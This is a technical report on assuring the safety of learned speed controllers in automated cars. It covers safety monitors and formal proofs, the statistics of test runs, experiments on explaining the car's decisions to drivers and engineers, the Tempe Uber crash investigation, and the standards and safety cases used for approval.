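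A monitor can prevent a bad controller from crashing. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, trained a network in the simulator highway-env to choose between braking, holding its speed and accelerating. They tested it behind a car that made emergency stops, with the controlled car's brakes at their weakest guaranteed strength. The network crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs. With a monitor it crashed in none, and its average reward rose from 5.44 to 16.47.

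Two kinds of monitor were tested. One replaced every rejected command with braking, while the other chose the permitted command that the network rated highest. Both prevented all the crashes, but every run began in a state from which braking could still prevent a collision. No monitor can prevent a collision if a car pulls in a few metres ahead and stops abruptly, leaving too little distance to brake.

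### Safety cages for a learned cruise controller

Kuutti, Bowden and Fallah (2021), in *Weakly Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Highway Driving via Virtual Safety Cages*, used simpler rules for a cruise controller that operates the pedals. The controller receives its speed, acceleration, speed relative to the car ahead and time headway, and tries to stay 2 seconds behind. Two "safety cages" each set a minimum level of braking:

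| Share of full braking | Time headway | Time to collision |
|---|---|---|
| None | Above 1.6 s | Above 2.5 s |
| Half | 1.0 s | 1.5 s |
| Full | 0.5 s or less | 1.0 s or less |

Between these points, the required braking rises as the time falls. The car applies the network's own braking or one of the two minimums, whichever is largest. Both measures are necessary because time to collision alone misses steady tailgating, as it does in the safety term of Zhu and colleagues.

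At 30 m/s, a headway of 1.6 seconds is 48 m. This is slightly more than the RSS gap of 46.5 m for two cars that both brake at 4 m/s², but less than half of the 102.75 m needed if the car ahead can brake twice as hard. Kuutti and colleagues set the thresholds to catch likely collisions in time without intervening too often. That is a reasonable compromise, but there is no proof that the thresholds always leave the car enough room to stop.

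The cages had their clearest effect during training, when the controller collided 30 times without them and not at all with them. With the cages, it also reached its best performance sooner, helped by a small penalty each time it triggered one.

Kuutti and colleagues then switched the cages off and tested each controller in 120 simulated drives of up to five minutes. They also included a much smaller network with deliberately poor settings.

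| Controller | Collisions in 120 drives | Shortest headway |
|---|---|---|
| Full network, trained without cages | 0 | 1.53 s |
| Full network, trained with cages | 0 | 1.69 s |
| Small network, trained without cages | 120 | 0 s |
| Small network, trained with cages | 0 | 0.79 s |

Kuutti and colleagues accept that the difference between the two full networks is too small to matter much. The small network crashed in every drive when trained without cages and in none when trained with them. With cage training, it also avoided collisions when another learned agent drove the car ahead and tried to cause them. But the cages were off in all these tests, so the results show their value in training, not how often they would intervene on the road or how many collisions they would prevent there.

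### What a monitor leaves open

A monitor depends on accurate measurements. In the 102.75 m example, overestimating the speed of the car ahead by 2 m/s reduces the calculated gap by almost 8 m. If the radar misses the car, the monitor permits any speed up to the limit. A monitor that shares its sensors with the network will be affected by the same errors at the same time, which is one reason Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want at least two independent systems to detect every object.

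Map errors have a similar effect. If the map places the 60 km/h sign 50 m too far along the road, a car that follows the bound exactly will pass the real sign at 79 km/h. If the map supplies the limit of a parallel road, a monitor working as designed will slow the car to 60 km/h on an open motorway.

The assumed braking strength can be wrong too. On a wet road, the car may brake at only 3 m/s² instead of the 4 m/s² set in the monitor, which increases the gap it needs from 103 m to about 145 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow for different values in rain, ice and snow, but the car then has to recognise the road surface correctly.

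Monitors can also cause needless braking. Suppose another car changes lanes and settles 40 m ahead of the automated car, with both travelling at 30 m/s. The gap is not shrinking, but it is far less than the 102.75 m that RSS requires. A monitor that applies the rule strictly and immediately will brake at 4 m/s² for about 1.7 seconds, slowing the car from 108 to about 83 km/h, which a passenger would probably call phantom braking.

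The driver behind may not expect it either. RSS makes the following driver responsible for keeping a safe distance. It doesn't require the car in front to speed up when someone approaches from behind, because that could conflict with its duty to brake. This may settle who is to blame for a rear-end collision, but it doesn't protect the passengers. Prebet and colleagues' monitor does accelerate away from a car behind, but their proof covers only one other car at a time. When one car is close ahead and another is close behind, braking for the first conflicts with accelerating away from the second.

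A policy may also come to depend on its monitor. If the monitor always brakes in time during training, the policy is less likely to learn to brake by itself, and it trains on few dangerous situations. The penalty for triggering a cage discourages this dependence, and switching the cages off for the final tests was the right way to check for it. The controllers in that study drove safely without the cages, but a different reward function could change the result, so every monitored policy needs the same test.

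### Proving that a network stays within the bounds

Engineers can try to prove in advance that the network never gives a forbidden command, instead of checking commands while the car is moving. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) do this in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* for a neural adaptive cruise controller that receives the gap and the closing speed and returns an acceleration.

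They begin with a rule for what any controller may do. It has to preserve the condition

closing speed² ≤ 2 × strongest braking × gap

which means that full braking can still prevent a collision. This is the speed-limit bound again, with the speed of the car ahead as the next limit. Using a theorem prover, software that checks every step of a mathematical proof, they show that a controller which follows the rule and acts at least every 0.1 seconds will never hit the car ahead, however long the trip.

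The remaining task is to show that the network follows the rule in every state that satisfies the condition. The software searches for forbidden commands in each region of inputs where the network's formula stays the same. Because the rule contains squared speeds, the software first approximates the rule's curved boundaries with straight lines, then checks every apparent violation against the exact rule.

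Each analysis took between 47 and 300 seconds on a laptop processor. For a network with four layers of 64 units, the analysis found that about 3% of the inputs led to unsafe commands, some of which caused crashes in simulation. Teuber and colleagues trained this network further, often starting in the unsafe regions. After two rounds, the software certified the network everywhere except at very small gaps, where an emergency braking rule would have to take over.

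This is a much stronger result than any number of simulated drives, but it holds only for a model in which the car ahead never changes speed. Two cars travelling 1 m apart at 30 m/s satisfy the condition because their closing speed is zero, whereas the RSS example would require a gap of 102.75 m. The model also sets maximum braking to 100 without stating a unit. If the unit is metres per second squared, that is about ten times what ordinary tyres can deliver. The study therefore demonstrates a method of proof but does not certify a usable cruise controller.

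Prebet and colleagues removed the main weakness by letting the car ahead brake or accelerate at any time, within fixed limits. They also let the following car's reaction time and braking strength vary. The theorem prover confirmed their rules, and each proof took less than two minutes. The monitor that prevented all the crashes is based on this proof.

The network itself failed, and in 3.6 hours the software found 14,917 regions of unsafe behaviour. Simulations started from those regions produced 538 crashes in ordinary simulated traffic and 3,593 when the car ahead made an emergency stop. Braking could have prevented all 538 crashes in ordinary traffic. Prebet and colleagues suggest that the network never learned to account for hard braking because it is so rare in the simulator's traffic.

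Their work also shows that a safety proof can fail to match how the simulated car behaves. In the simulator's original settings, the command "brake" lowered the target speed by 5 m/s, so a car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s would respond by accelerating to 15 m/s. A proof that braking keeps the car safe would not hold for that car, and the researchers had to change the settings before they could verify anything. Some simulated crashes also happened even when the car braked as the proof required, but these disappeared when the simulator calculated the motion in finer steps.

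Network size is another obstacle, since the worst-case computing time grows exponentially with the number of units. The largest networks Teuber and colleagues verified contained 270 units, while the LongiControl actor of Liessner and colleagues has 512. The proof can be easier if a distilled decision tree drives the car.

### What clean test runs are worth

Testing needs no model of the network, and it can include the real brakes and sensors. Its weakness is arithmetic. If a controller fails with probability p in each run, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives, for large n,

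p ≈ 3 / n

After n clean runs, an engineer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. With 3,000 clean runs, the bound is 0.1% per run. If each run lasts five minutes, that still allows one failure every 83 hours of driving.

By this measure, the cage-trained controller's 120 drives without a collision support a failure rate of at most 2.5% per drive, or one collision in 40 drives. The car ahead braked hard only about once an hour, so the ten hours of testing included roughly ten emergency stops. With no collisions in ten stops, the failure rate could still be as high as 26% per stop.

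The bound also holds only for the conditions that the tests sample. If 1% of 3,000 runs include a car cutting in, the engineer has tested about 30 cut-ins, and the bound for cut-ins is close to 10%. Testing more of them is easy in a simulator, but the engineer then has to know how common cut-ins are in real traffic to get an overall failure rate. The runs must also be independent, because repeating the same starting situation 3,000 times in a simulator without randomness amounts to one test.

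After their original network failed, Prebet and colleagues trained a smaller one, with two layers of 16 units, in traffic that often made emergency stops. It drove 1,000 test runs behind a braking car without a crash, which would support an upper bound of 0.3% on the probability of a crash per run. Verification then found 11,059 unsafe regions in 1.9 hours. Simulations from those regions produced 4,852 crashes in ordinary traffic and 8,713 with emergency stops. The test runs could have missed these regions, so an assessor who had seen only those runs would not have known about them.

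For very rare events, the number of runs needed becomes impractical. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that human drivers have one fatal accident per million hours, and think the public will expect automated cars to be a thousand times safer. By the 3/n rule, showing this would take three billion hours without a fatal accident. They add that a simulator that predicts accidents well for one policy may not do so for another, because a new policy might confuse human drivers in a way that the simulated drivers don't reproduce.

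One advantage of a monitor is that tests of its braking assumptions, sensors and response time remain largely valid after engineers retrain the network. But the new network may bring the car into situations that the old one avoided, so engineers still have to test the network and monitor together.

### What still needs explaining once a monitor is in place

The bounds in this section limit how fast a car may go and how hard it may accelerate, but they never stop it from braking. If the network brakes at 4 m/s² on an empty motorway, the command satisfies every bound and the monitor passes it on. An engineer could add a rule against hard braking without a visible reason, but the rule might then block the network when it had correctly reacted to something the monitor's sensors had missed. A monitor can therefore do little about phantom braking, the fault that brought hundreds of complaints to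 the American regulator. A log of both commands would show whether the monitor or the network had braked, but not why the network did.

When the monitor intervenes, the log shows the reason, for example that the gap was 60 m and the rule required 75 m. It doesn't show why the network didn't slow down. A single intervention may not be worth investigating, but if the monitor has to brake before every 60 km/h sign, the network has probably learned something wrong or is receiving the limit too late, and passengers will feel the late braking each time. To find the cause, engineers have to examine the network's inputs, reward function and training drives.

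## Do explanations help drivers, engineers and crash investigators?

In an example from the previous section, a safety monitor braked for 1.7 seconds because another car had moved in 40 m ahead. A driver supervising that car would have less than two seconds to decide whether to override the braking. An engineer could spend a week on the same event, and a crash investigator several months. An explanation that helps one of them may be useless to another, so researchers have to measure its effect on each. No published experiment seems to have given people explanations of a learned speed controller and checked whether they supervised, repaired or investigated it better, so the evidence so far comes from other systems.

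### What to tell a driver before the car brakes

The closest experiment on drivers tested explanations of automatic braking. *Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2014) studied 64 students in a simulator built from part of a Ford Mustang. The students drove a 12 km course themselves, but the car braked automatically when debris or a jaywalker suddenly appeared. About a second before it braked, one group heard what the car was doing ("Car is braking"), another heard the reason ("Obstacle ahead"), a third heard both, and a fourth heard no message.

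Koo and colleagues recorded collisions, speeding, traffic-light violations, missed stop signs, driving time and how often the car ran over the road edge. Only the last differed significantly. Drivers who heard only "Car is braking" ran over the road edge 2.8 times on average, against 1.1 times for those who heard both messages. Koo and colleagues suggest that a message about the action alone makes drivers feel that the car is in charge, so they pay less attention even to steering.

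That is plausible, but the evidence is weak. Each group had only 16 drivers. A difference this large would arise by chance in about 1% of comparisons, but with six independent measures the chance of at least one such result is about 6%. The effect was also on steering, and the messages did not significantly change collisions or speeding.

Drivers who heard a reason rated the car as more intelligent, helpful and reliable. Those who heard both the car's action and the reason drove most safely, but felt worst about the message. Koo and colleagues think it was too much to take in at that moment. They recommend giving both in safety-critical situations and the reason alone otherwise. A carmaker that relied on customer surveys would probably never choose the combined message.

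The stated reason was also always true, because the researchers had programmed both the obstacle and the message. With a learned controller, nobody can guarantee that the stated reason is true.

Timing is another difficulty. *Trust in Autonomous Cars Increases When Vehicles Explain Actions Before Executing*, published by DBusiness, reports that University of Michigan researchers found explanations increased trust only if they came before the action. But a controller like the one trained on LongiControl chooses a command for only the next tenth of a second. To warn the driver a second ahead, the car would have to simulate its next ten commands. This is feasible before a speed-limit sign at a known position, but not before another car cuts in unexpectedly.

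One way to avoid overload is to explain less often. In *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026), a language model compares the passenger's latest request with the car's action and surroundings. It triggers an explanation only if the action conflicts with the request "for a clear safety reason", for example if the car slows down after the passenger asked it to go faster. Taken literally, this rule excludes phantom braking, which has no clear safety reason and is probably what passengers would most want explained.

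### A correct command with a wrong reason

Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, tested what happens when a car drives well but gives a wrong explanation. They showed 232 people simulated driving videos of 10 to 30 seconds. Each person saw nine scenes in three versions that differed only in the explanation. When the car braked for a pedestrian, for example, the accurate explanation was "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." The second version named a cyclist instead, and the third also described the car as merging right.

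| Rating after the video | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0–10) | 6.4 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Comfort relying on the car (0–10) | 4.6 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| Confidence in the car's driving (0–10) | 5.2 | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| Would rely on the car and not take over | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |

Kaufman and colleagues were surprised that confidence in the driving fell, since the driving was identical. The drop isn't clearly a mistake, because a car that announces a cyclist when a pedestrian is crossing may have misidentified the person, and that could matter on another occasion. Confidence fell by about another 0.45 points when the action the car wrongly announced would have caused a crash.

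The last row is more worrying because the car handled every scene correctly, so taking over would not have helped and might have added a risk. But the participants only gave ratings and never had to take over. They also saw each scene with all three explanations, which probably made the errors easier to notice than they would be on an ordinary trip.

### A test on a real self-driving car

In September 2026, *Nature* published a study of CW-Net, an explanation system developed by MIT and the robotaxi company Motional. Infobae's *El MIT creó un sistema para descifrar el razonamiento* (2026) describes it as a module inside the neural network that plans the car's path. The module turns the network's internal calculations into concepts such as "near cyclist" or "approaching a stopped vehicle", and the final stage can use only these concepts to choose a path. The explanation is therefore part of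 the decision, unlike SHAP values, which are calculated separately afterwards.

On a private track, the car repeatedly stopped when it came close to a cyclist. The safety driver assumed that it had recognised the cyclist, but the concepts indicated that the planner had not and had chosen a path that would have led to a collision. Emergency braking had stopped the car at the last moment. Drivers who know this can slow down earlier or take over.

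An earlier version of the paper, *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (2024), concludes that CW-Net helps drivers anticipate the car's mistakes. Infobae reports that the explanations made participants better at predicting how the car would react, on the track and in simulation studies. The simulation studies used real situations from Las Vegas and non-expert participants.

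There are several reasons for caution:

- The 2024 version reports that CW-Net was unable to detect the cyclist concept, and offers two possible reasons. There may have been too few cyclists in the training scenes, or the method for training the concepts may have worked badly. In the second case, the missing concept may reveal little about what the original planner had learned.
- The planner chooses a whole path, not just a speed, so the result may not carry over to a learned speed controller.
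- Most of the nine authors listed in Motional's *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* were members of the company's own team, according to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*.

A simple log of emergency braking would also have corrected the safety driver's mistake about the cyclist, because it would have recorded that the planner had not stopped the car. CW-Net added a likely reason for the planner's failure, which is more useful to an engineer than to the driver. The Rundown's *MIT's CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* (2026) notes that researchers still have to show that drivers can get such insight early enough to intervene reliably.

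### Can engineers find the fault?

To repair a controller, an engineer needs to understand how it generally behaves and predict where it will fail. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) measured both abilities in 124 people, using a reinforcement-learning agent in a simple strategy game. None of the participants had taken a course in AI, so the results are only a rough guide to how engineers would perform.

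At each of 14 points in the game, the participants predicted which of four areas the agent would attack, then saw its choice. Along with the choice, one group saw saliency maps, another saw bars showing the agent's estimate for each part of the reward, a third saw both, and a control group saw no explanation. At the end, all participants described how the agent made its decisions.

The group with both explanations gave significantly better descriptions than the control group, but no group became better at predicting the agent over the 14 decisions. At most 25% of each group predicted certain counter-intuitive choices by the agent, which is no better than guessing. At three other points, the group with both explanations did worst and the control group did best. People with both explanations ran out of time on 17 occasions, compared with 10 for all the other groups combined.

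A person can therefore give a good general account of an agent and still fail to predict its next decision. The general account may be enough for an engineer choosing what to test, but a supervising driver needs to predict what the agent will do next.

The agent also had a real fault, which Anderson and colleagues call paranoia. It predicted penalties for attacking its own side, although after training it made such attacks only when it had no other option. The fault came from SARSA, a learning algorithm whose estimates include the random moves an agent makes during training. Because a speed controller trained this way sometimes accelerates at random while learning, it might overestimate the danger of a normal gap and brake too early. The DDPG algorithm that Liessner and colleagues used avoids this cause because its critic estimates the return as if the actor's later commands had no randomness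 added.

Only eight participants noticed the paranoia, all of them from the group that saw the reward bars, where they made up roughly one in eight. Nobody had asked participants to look for faults, so a deliberate search might find more. Still, a developer could not rely on a method with this detection rate.

In another prediction task, saliency maps helped people no more than plain screenshots did. The task, reported in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), was to predict the moves of an agent that had learned to play Pac-Man, and the maps showed the objects that mattered most to the agent.

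No published study seems to have given engineers a mixture of sound and faulty speed controllers and counted how many of the faulty ones they found. Pankiewicz and Kowalczyk found two coding errors using attribution, but they were examining their own controllers, and no comparison group looked for the same errors without it.

### What explained the Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into an automated test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the vehicle's logs. The car was travelling at about 72 km/h when its sensors first detected her.

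| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
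| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the record of the pedestrian's earlier positions. It therefore kept treating her as an object that was standing still or following the lane, although she was steadily crossing the road.

The system registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second in such cases while it checked the hazard or the operator took over, but it did not alert the operator when the delay began. The delay was partly meant to prevent phantom braking, where a false alarm causes an unnecessary extreme manoeuvre. When the delay ended, the system could no longer avoid the collision. Its design did not allow it to brake hard just to reduce the impact, and the car hit the pedestrian at 63 km/h.

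The logged speeds show how much the delay mattered. The car was about 22 m from the point of impact 1.2 seconds before the crash. Immediate braking at the system's maximum of 7 m/s² would have reduced the impact speed to about 28 km/h, but the system could increase braking by only 5 m/s² each second, so the impact speed would still have been about 56 km/h. The discarded positions mattered more than the delay, because if the system had predicted her path correctly 2.6 seconds before the crash, it could have stopped the car in about 42 m under the same limits, with about 50 m available.

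Investigators explained the crash without attributing any network's output to its inputs, but they needed the logged classifications, predictions and actions, and the rules that connected them. Uber then changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes, and to brake as hard as the system allows even when braking can't prevent a collision.

The table doesn't show why the classification kept changing, which attribution might have helped explain. But no explanation of the software could have covered everything that went wrong. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up only about a second before the impact. The NTSB also found that Uber's oversight of its operators was inadequate.

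### What a learned speed policy would have to record

The Tempe log was informative because the system produced readable intermediate results, such as "bicycle" and "not moving". A learned speed policy turns its inputs directly into a command, so an investigator would have to run the network again. The legal duty to store safety-related data does not necessarily cover everything needed for this:

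| Data to record | Use in an investigation |
|---|---|
| Every input exactly as the policy received it, with the time | Repeating the decision |
| The sensor detections and map data behind those inputs | Finding out whether an input was wrong |
| The policy's own command | Checking that the replay is correct |
| Each monitor intervention, with the rule and measurements that triggered it | Separating the monitor's braking from the policy's |
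| The final command and the car's actual acceleration | Detecting a delay or fault in the brakes |
| The version of the network, its input scaling, the monitor's settings and the map | Restoring the software that was running |
| The driver's pedal use and any messages shown | Establishing who was in control and what the driver knew |

The record must also include the policy's memory of earlier inputs, if it has one, and any random numbers it used to choose commands.

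If the replay doesn't produce the recorded command, the software version is probably wrong or an input is missing. Even a correct replay covers only one decision, so investigators must simulate the car and the other traffic to find out whether a different command would have prevented the crash.

### Confidence without better judgement

An explanation can make people more confident in a controller without helping them notice when it is wrong. Kaufman and colleagues cite an experiment by Cabitza and colleagues in which non-experts tended to miss errors in explanations and believe the system anyway. Specialists may also be misled, since Atrey and colleagues found that researchers' explanations based on saliency maps were often highly subjective and impossible to disprove.

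Evaluations that ask people which explanation they prefer could favour one that is fluent but false. In the evaluation of *UniDrive* (2026), a system that describes risks in driving scenes, 25 licensed drivers chose which model's explanation they thought was better.

There is also evidence that explanations can reduce misplaced trust. Kaufman and colleagues' participants lost confidence when the explanations were wrong, and the concepts from CW-Net corrected a safety driver's excessive trust in the car. Explanations reduced over-reliance in some of the studies that Kaufman and colleagues cite and increased it in others.

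The difference may partly depend on whether people can check the explanation. A passenger can look through the windscreen and see that the "cyclist" in the explanation is a pedestrian. But neither a driver nor an engineer can tell by looking whether a share of −0.45 for the gap is right, so without fidelity tests they have to trust it.

To measure how well drivers judge the car, researchers need situations in which it is right and situations in which it is wrong. Suppose drivers let the car continue in 60% of both kinds, and an explanation raises both figures to 80%. The drivers trust the car more, but they now miss 80% of its mistakes instead of 60%. Koo and colleagues' car braked only for real hazards, and Kaufman and colleagues removed the three scenes in which their car had driven imperfectly, so neither experiment could have shown whether explanations make people miss a car's mistakes.

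## Which claims in a safety case can an explanation support?

A manufacturer seeking approval for an automated vehicle under the new UN rules has to write a safety case, which could well include SHAP diagrams of its speed controller. Whether these diagrams count as evidence depends on what the manufacturer claims they show.

### From claim to evidence

A safety case starts with a claim about the whole vehicle, such as "the speed control is acceptably safe on the roads where it operates". Nobody can test that directly. Engineers therefore divide it into smaller claims until each is narrow enough for a test, a proof or a review. *Safety Cases Explained*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that they have to state their assumptions clearly. One branch of the argument might look like this:

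- Claim: the car does not exceed the speed limits it receives.
- Reasoning: a safety monitor overrides any command that would leave the car too fast to slow down before the next sign.
- Evidence: a proof of the monitor's rule, tests of its software and measurements of the brakes.
- Assumptions: each new limit arrives at least 150 m before the sign, and the brakes can slow the car at 3 m/s².

Safety engineers often draw such arguments as diagrams in Goal Structuring Notation, which has a different shape for each kind of element. An assessor can then look for weak steps in the argument. For example, the brake measurements, even if accurate, do not support the claim for wet roads if the engineers took them all on dry ones.

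### What the standards require

Four standards shape these arguments for road vehicles:

- ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems, and it requires engineers to trace safety requirements through the design and testing of all software, including learned components.
- ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise when nothing is broken, so engineers have to look for situations in which a learned component works as built but gives an unsafe output.
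- ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), usually cited as ISO/PAS 8800, requires safety requirements for the AI system and an assurance argument, which the manufacturer must re-evaluate while the vehicles are in use.
- UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case for the whole product, including its machine learning.

A policy that brakes too late for a sign is mainly a matter for ISO 21448, because the network is calculating what its weights determine. ISO 26262 fits such a component poorly. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* lists four difficulties that Salay and colleagues identified. Two training runs on the same data can produce different networks, the training may omit dangerous situations, the measured error rate may be unreliable, and people can't interpret the trained network. A perfect explanation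 method would remove only the last difficulty.

ISO/PAS 8800 is meant to fill the gap, but ISO says the document does not go into detail on specific methods such as deep neural networks. Its section on refining safety requirements deals with supervised learning, in which the training data contain the correct answers. A reinforcement-learning speed controller learns by trial and error, so there are no correct answers to compare its commands with.

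### AMLAS and its version for reinforcement learning

AMLAS, a more detailed procedure developed at the University of York, produces the part of the safety case that concerns a learned component. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) describe it in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to a pedestrian emergency braking system and counts 34 pieces of evidence that the process generates.

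AMLAS focuses on supervised learning. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to reinforcement learning as AMLAS-RL. The last column of the table below separates the uses of explanations that AMLAS mentions from others that seem possible.

| Stage | What engineers produce | Change in AMLAS-RL | Place for an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
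| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements for the learned component | None | None |
| 2. Safety requirements | Requirements that developers can train and test for | They concern sequences of actions, so they overlap with those for the whole system | Possible: a requirement that people can interpret the output |
| 3. Data management | Data for training and testing | Plans for training, internal tests and independent verification replace the datasets | Possible: expected attributions, written into the verification plan |
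| 4. Model learning | The trained model and a log of design decisions | The log includes the reward function | In AMLAS: choosing a readable model |
| 5. Verification | Test results or proofs for each requirement | Tests also look for behaviour that scores well but is undesirable | In AMLAS: experts judge whether explanations are understandable |
| 6. Deployment | Integration tests and a log of erroneous outputs | The log covers sequences of states | Possible: diagnosing logged errors |

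For Stage 5 of AMLAS, Hawkins and colleagues give the example of an eye-disease system that marks regions on a scan before it makes a diagnosis. Evaluators can test whether clinicians understand this explanation by showing them the marked scan without the diagnosis, but this doesn't test whether the diagnosis is right. AMLAS relies on tests, proofs or both to verify each safety requirement, and anyone who adds another kind of evidence has to justify it. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) notes that the safety requirements always concern the model's performance and robustness.

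Imrie and colleagues acknowledge that people struggle to interpret learned policies, but none of the outputs they list for the six stages is an explanation. Their example is a simulated delivery vehicle, trained with DDPG, that steers using 48 range-sensor readings. It must reach its destination before its energy runs out in at least 60% of trips, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and hit an obstacle in at most 10% of trips. The developers tested it from random starting positions. A separate team then repeated these tests and added starts close to the obstacle, which the developers had not known about.

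| | Developers: 1,000 random starts | Verifiers: 500 random starts | Verifiers: 250 starts near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the destination | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average time steps in unsafe zones | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 |
| Hit the obstacle | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

Imrie and colleagues conclude that the vehicle met its requirements from random starts but failed two of them near the obstacle, so the developers should return to Stage 3. The separate tests were worthwhile, but the random tests are weaker evidence than this conclusion suggests. With 1,000 trips, a success rate of 60.2% is uncertain by about three percentage points, so the true rate could well be below 60%. An average of 15.5 time steps also doesn't show that every trip stayed below 20. An assessor could find both gaps by comparing each requirement's wording with the measurement, without any explanation of the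 network.

### Are explanations evidence at all?

McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence explainability*, think explanations can form part of a safety case, for instance by helping to justify the choice of model to a regulator. However, they distinguish describing a decision from justifying it. An attribution can describe how much the next speed limit contributed to a braking command, but people have to justify braking that hard and answer for their choice of training data and model.

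McDermid and colleagues' main example is a pair of networks that predict whether a hospital patient is ready to come off a ventilator. The networks were almost equally accurate, at 86.5% and 87.1%, but an attribution method showed that they relied on different inputs. The first gave almost no weight to age, gender or ethnicity, and more weight than the second to factors that clinicians would consider, such as the depth of the patient's breaths. McDermid and colleagues conclude that performance figures alone are not enough to judge a model. They also warn that ignoring gender does not make a network unbiased.

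This is a good argument for using explanations to choose between models that tests cannot distinguish. It would be stronger if the network with the more sensible attributions had also performed better at another hospital, but McDermid and colleagues report no such comparison.

They also match methods to users. An accident investigator might use SHAP and counterfactual explanations, while a regulator deciding on approval might want a readable model or, if the model is unreadable, the training examples that most influenced it. They do not accept Rudin's view that only readable models should make critical decisions. They doubt that drivers of automated vehicles could use explanations while travelling, and think a more powerful network might be justifiable in these vehicles if investigators can still analyse incidents.

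McDermid and colleagues expect explanations to become more important in assurance, partly because the testing of learned systems is unlikely to become as rigorous as that of conventional software. A greater need for explanations doesn't make them more accurate. In *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2022) use explanations to check whether predictions rest on clinically meaningful factors, but see no role for them in showing that the software is correctly built. They conclude that explanation methods are "not sufficient in themselves to assure safety".

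*Every Explanation Is a Simplification*, a more critical essay on Substack, argues that organisations respond to regulatory pressure by producing SHAP plots that look like evidence of compliance. It also argues that a misleading plot is worse than none because it creates an appearance of understanding. A safety case that includes such a plot has the same problem. In medicine, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) criticise similar expectations in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*. Jessica's blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* attributes part of the problem to researchers never having properly established what an explanation is supposed to do.

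These criticisms apply fully to a SHAP diagram in an appendix on "transparency", but less to an explanation that supports one stated claim and could have counted against the controller. The difficulty is finding claims that an explanation can test in this way.

### Six claims about one speed controller

The example here is an invented controller with nine inputs: the seven from LongiControl, plus the gap and the closing speed. It commands an acceleration in m/s². Its ODD covers main roads and motorways with limits from 50 to 120 km/h, where the limit never drops by more than 60 km/h at once. A separate monitor enforces the speed limits and the safe gap.

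Under AMLAS, a separate, non-learned component can reduce what the safety case has to establish about the learned one. Here, the monitor leaves much less to establish about speeding and short gaps, but it doesn't help with needless braking because it never stops the policy from braking.

| Claim | What an explanation contributes | What it cannot show | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The requirements and reward are adequate | Which objective prevailed in a surprising decision | A hazard or penalty that nobody thought of | Hazard analysis, review of the reward, rewards calculated for known drives |
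| The policy uses the relevant inputs | Which inputs received credit, and any surprising ones | That the policy uses them correctly | Changing the inputs and rerunning the policy |
| The car stays within the limit and keeps the safe gap | Suggestions for tests | Any bound on speed or distance | The monitor, a proof of its rule, and tests of sensors and brakes |
| The car behaves acceptably across the ODD | Situations worth testing, especially for needless braking | Behaviour in situations nobody sampled | Random and targeted tests, in simulation and on roads |
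| An update has not changed the policy's reasons | A comparison of attributions before and after | That unchanged attributions mean unchanged driving | A comparison of commands, and repeated verification |
| Investigators can find the cause of an incident | Which inputs mattered, and what would have changed the command | Whether the inputs were true | Complete records, exact replay and practice investigations |

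Engineers can check much of the reward by hand. The formula that Imrie and colleagues print gives a collision a value of −10 and then subtracts it, so a crash would add 10 points to the reward. The vehicle hit the obstacle in fewer than 8% of the tests, so the error was presumably only in the printed formula and not in the program. Calculating the reward for a single collision would have exposed it. An explanation becomes useful later, if the trained policy behaves oddly, because reward decomposition can show that comfort outweighed safety. But if the reward has no penalty for braking sharply in front of a close follower, the decomposition can't show that the penalty is missing, and engineers have to find the omission through the hazard analysis.

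Attribution is most useful for the claim about inputs. During training, the car drives close to the speed limit most of the time, so a network could learn to use the car's own speed as a substitute for the limit. Tests in which the car drives at the limit might not reveal this. If attribution gave the limit almost no credit, the engineers would have a reason to hold the car's speed constant, change the limit and run the policy again. A good result would give them more reason to expect their other test results to carry over to new roads, although it would not show that the car brakes early enough.

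Testing across the whole ODD needs both random and targeted situations, as the delivery vehicle shows. Jia and colleagues suggest using counterfactual explanations to measure robustness, since a model is harder to fool if its inputs have to change more before its output does. This measure could mislead an assessor of a speed controller, because a policy whose command hardly changes as the closing speed rises would look very robust but be dangerous.

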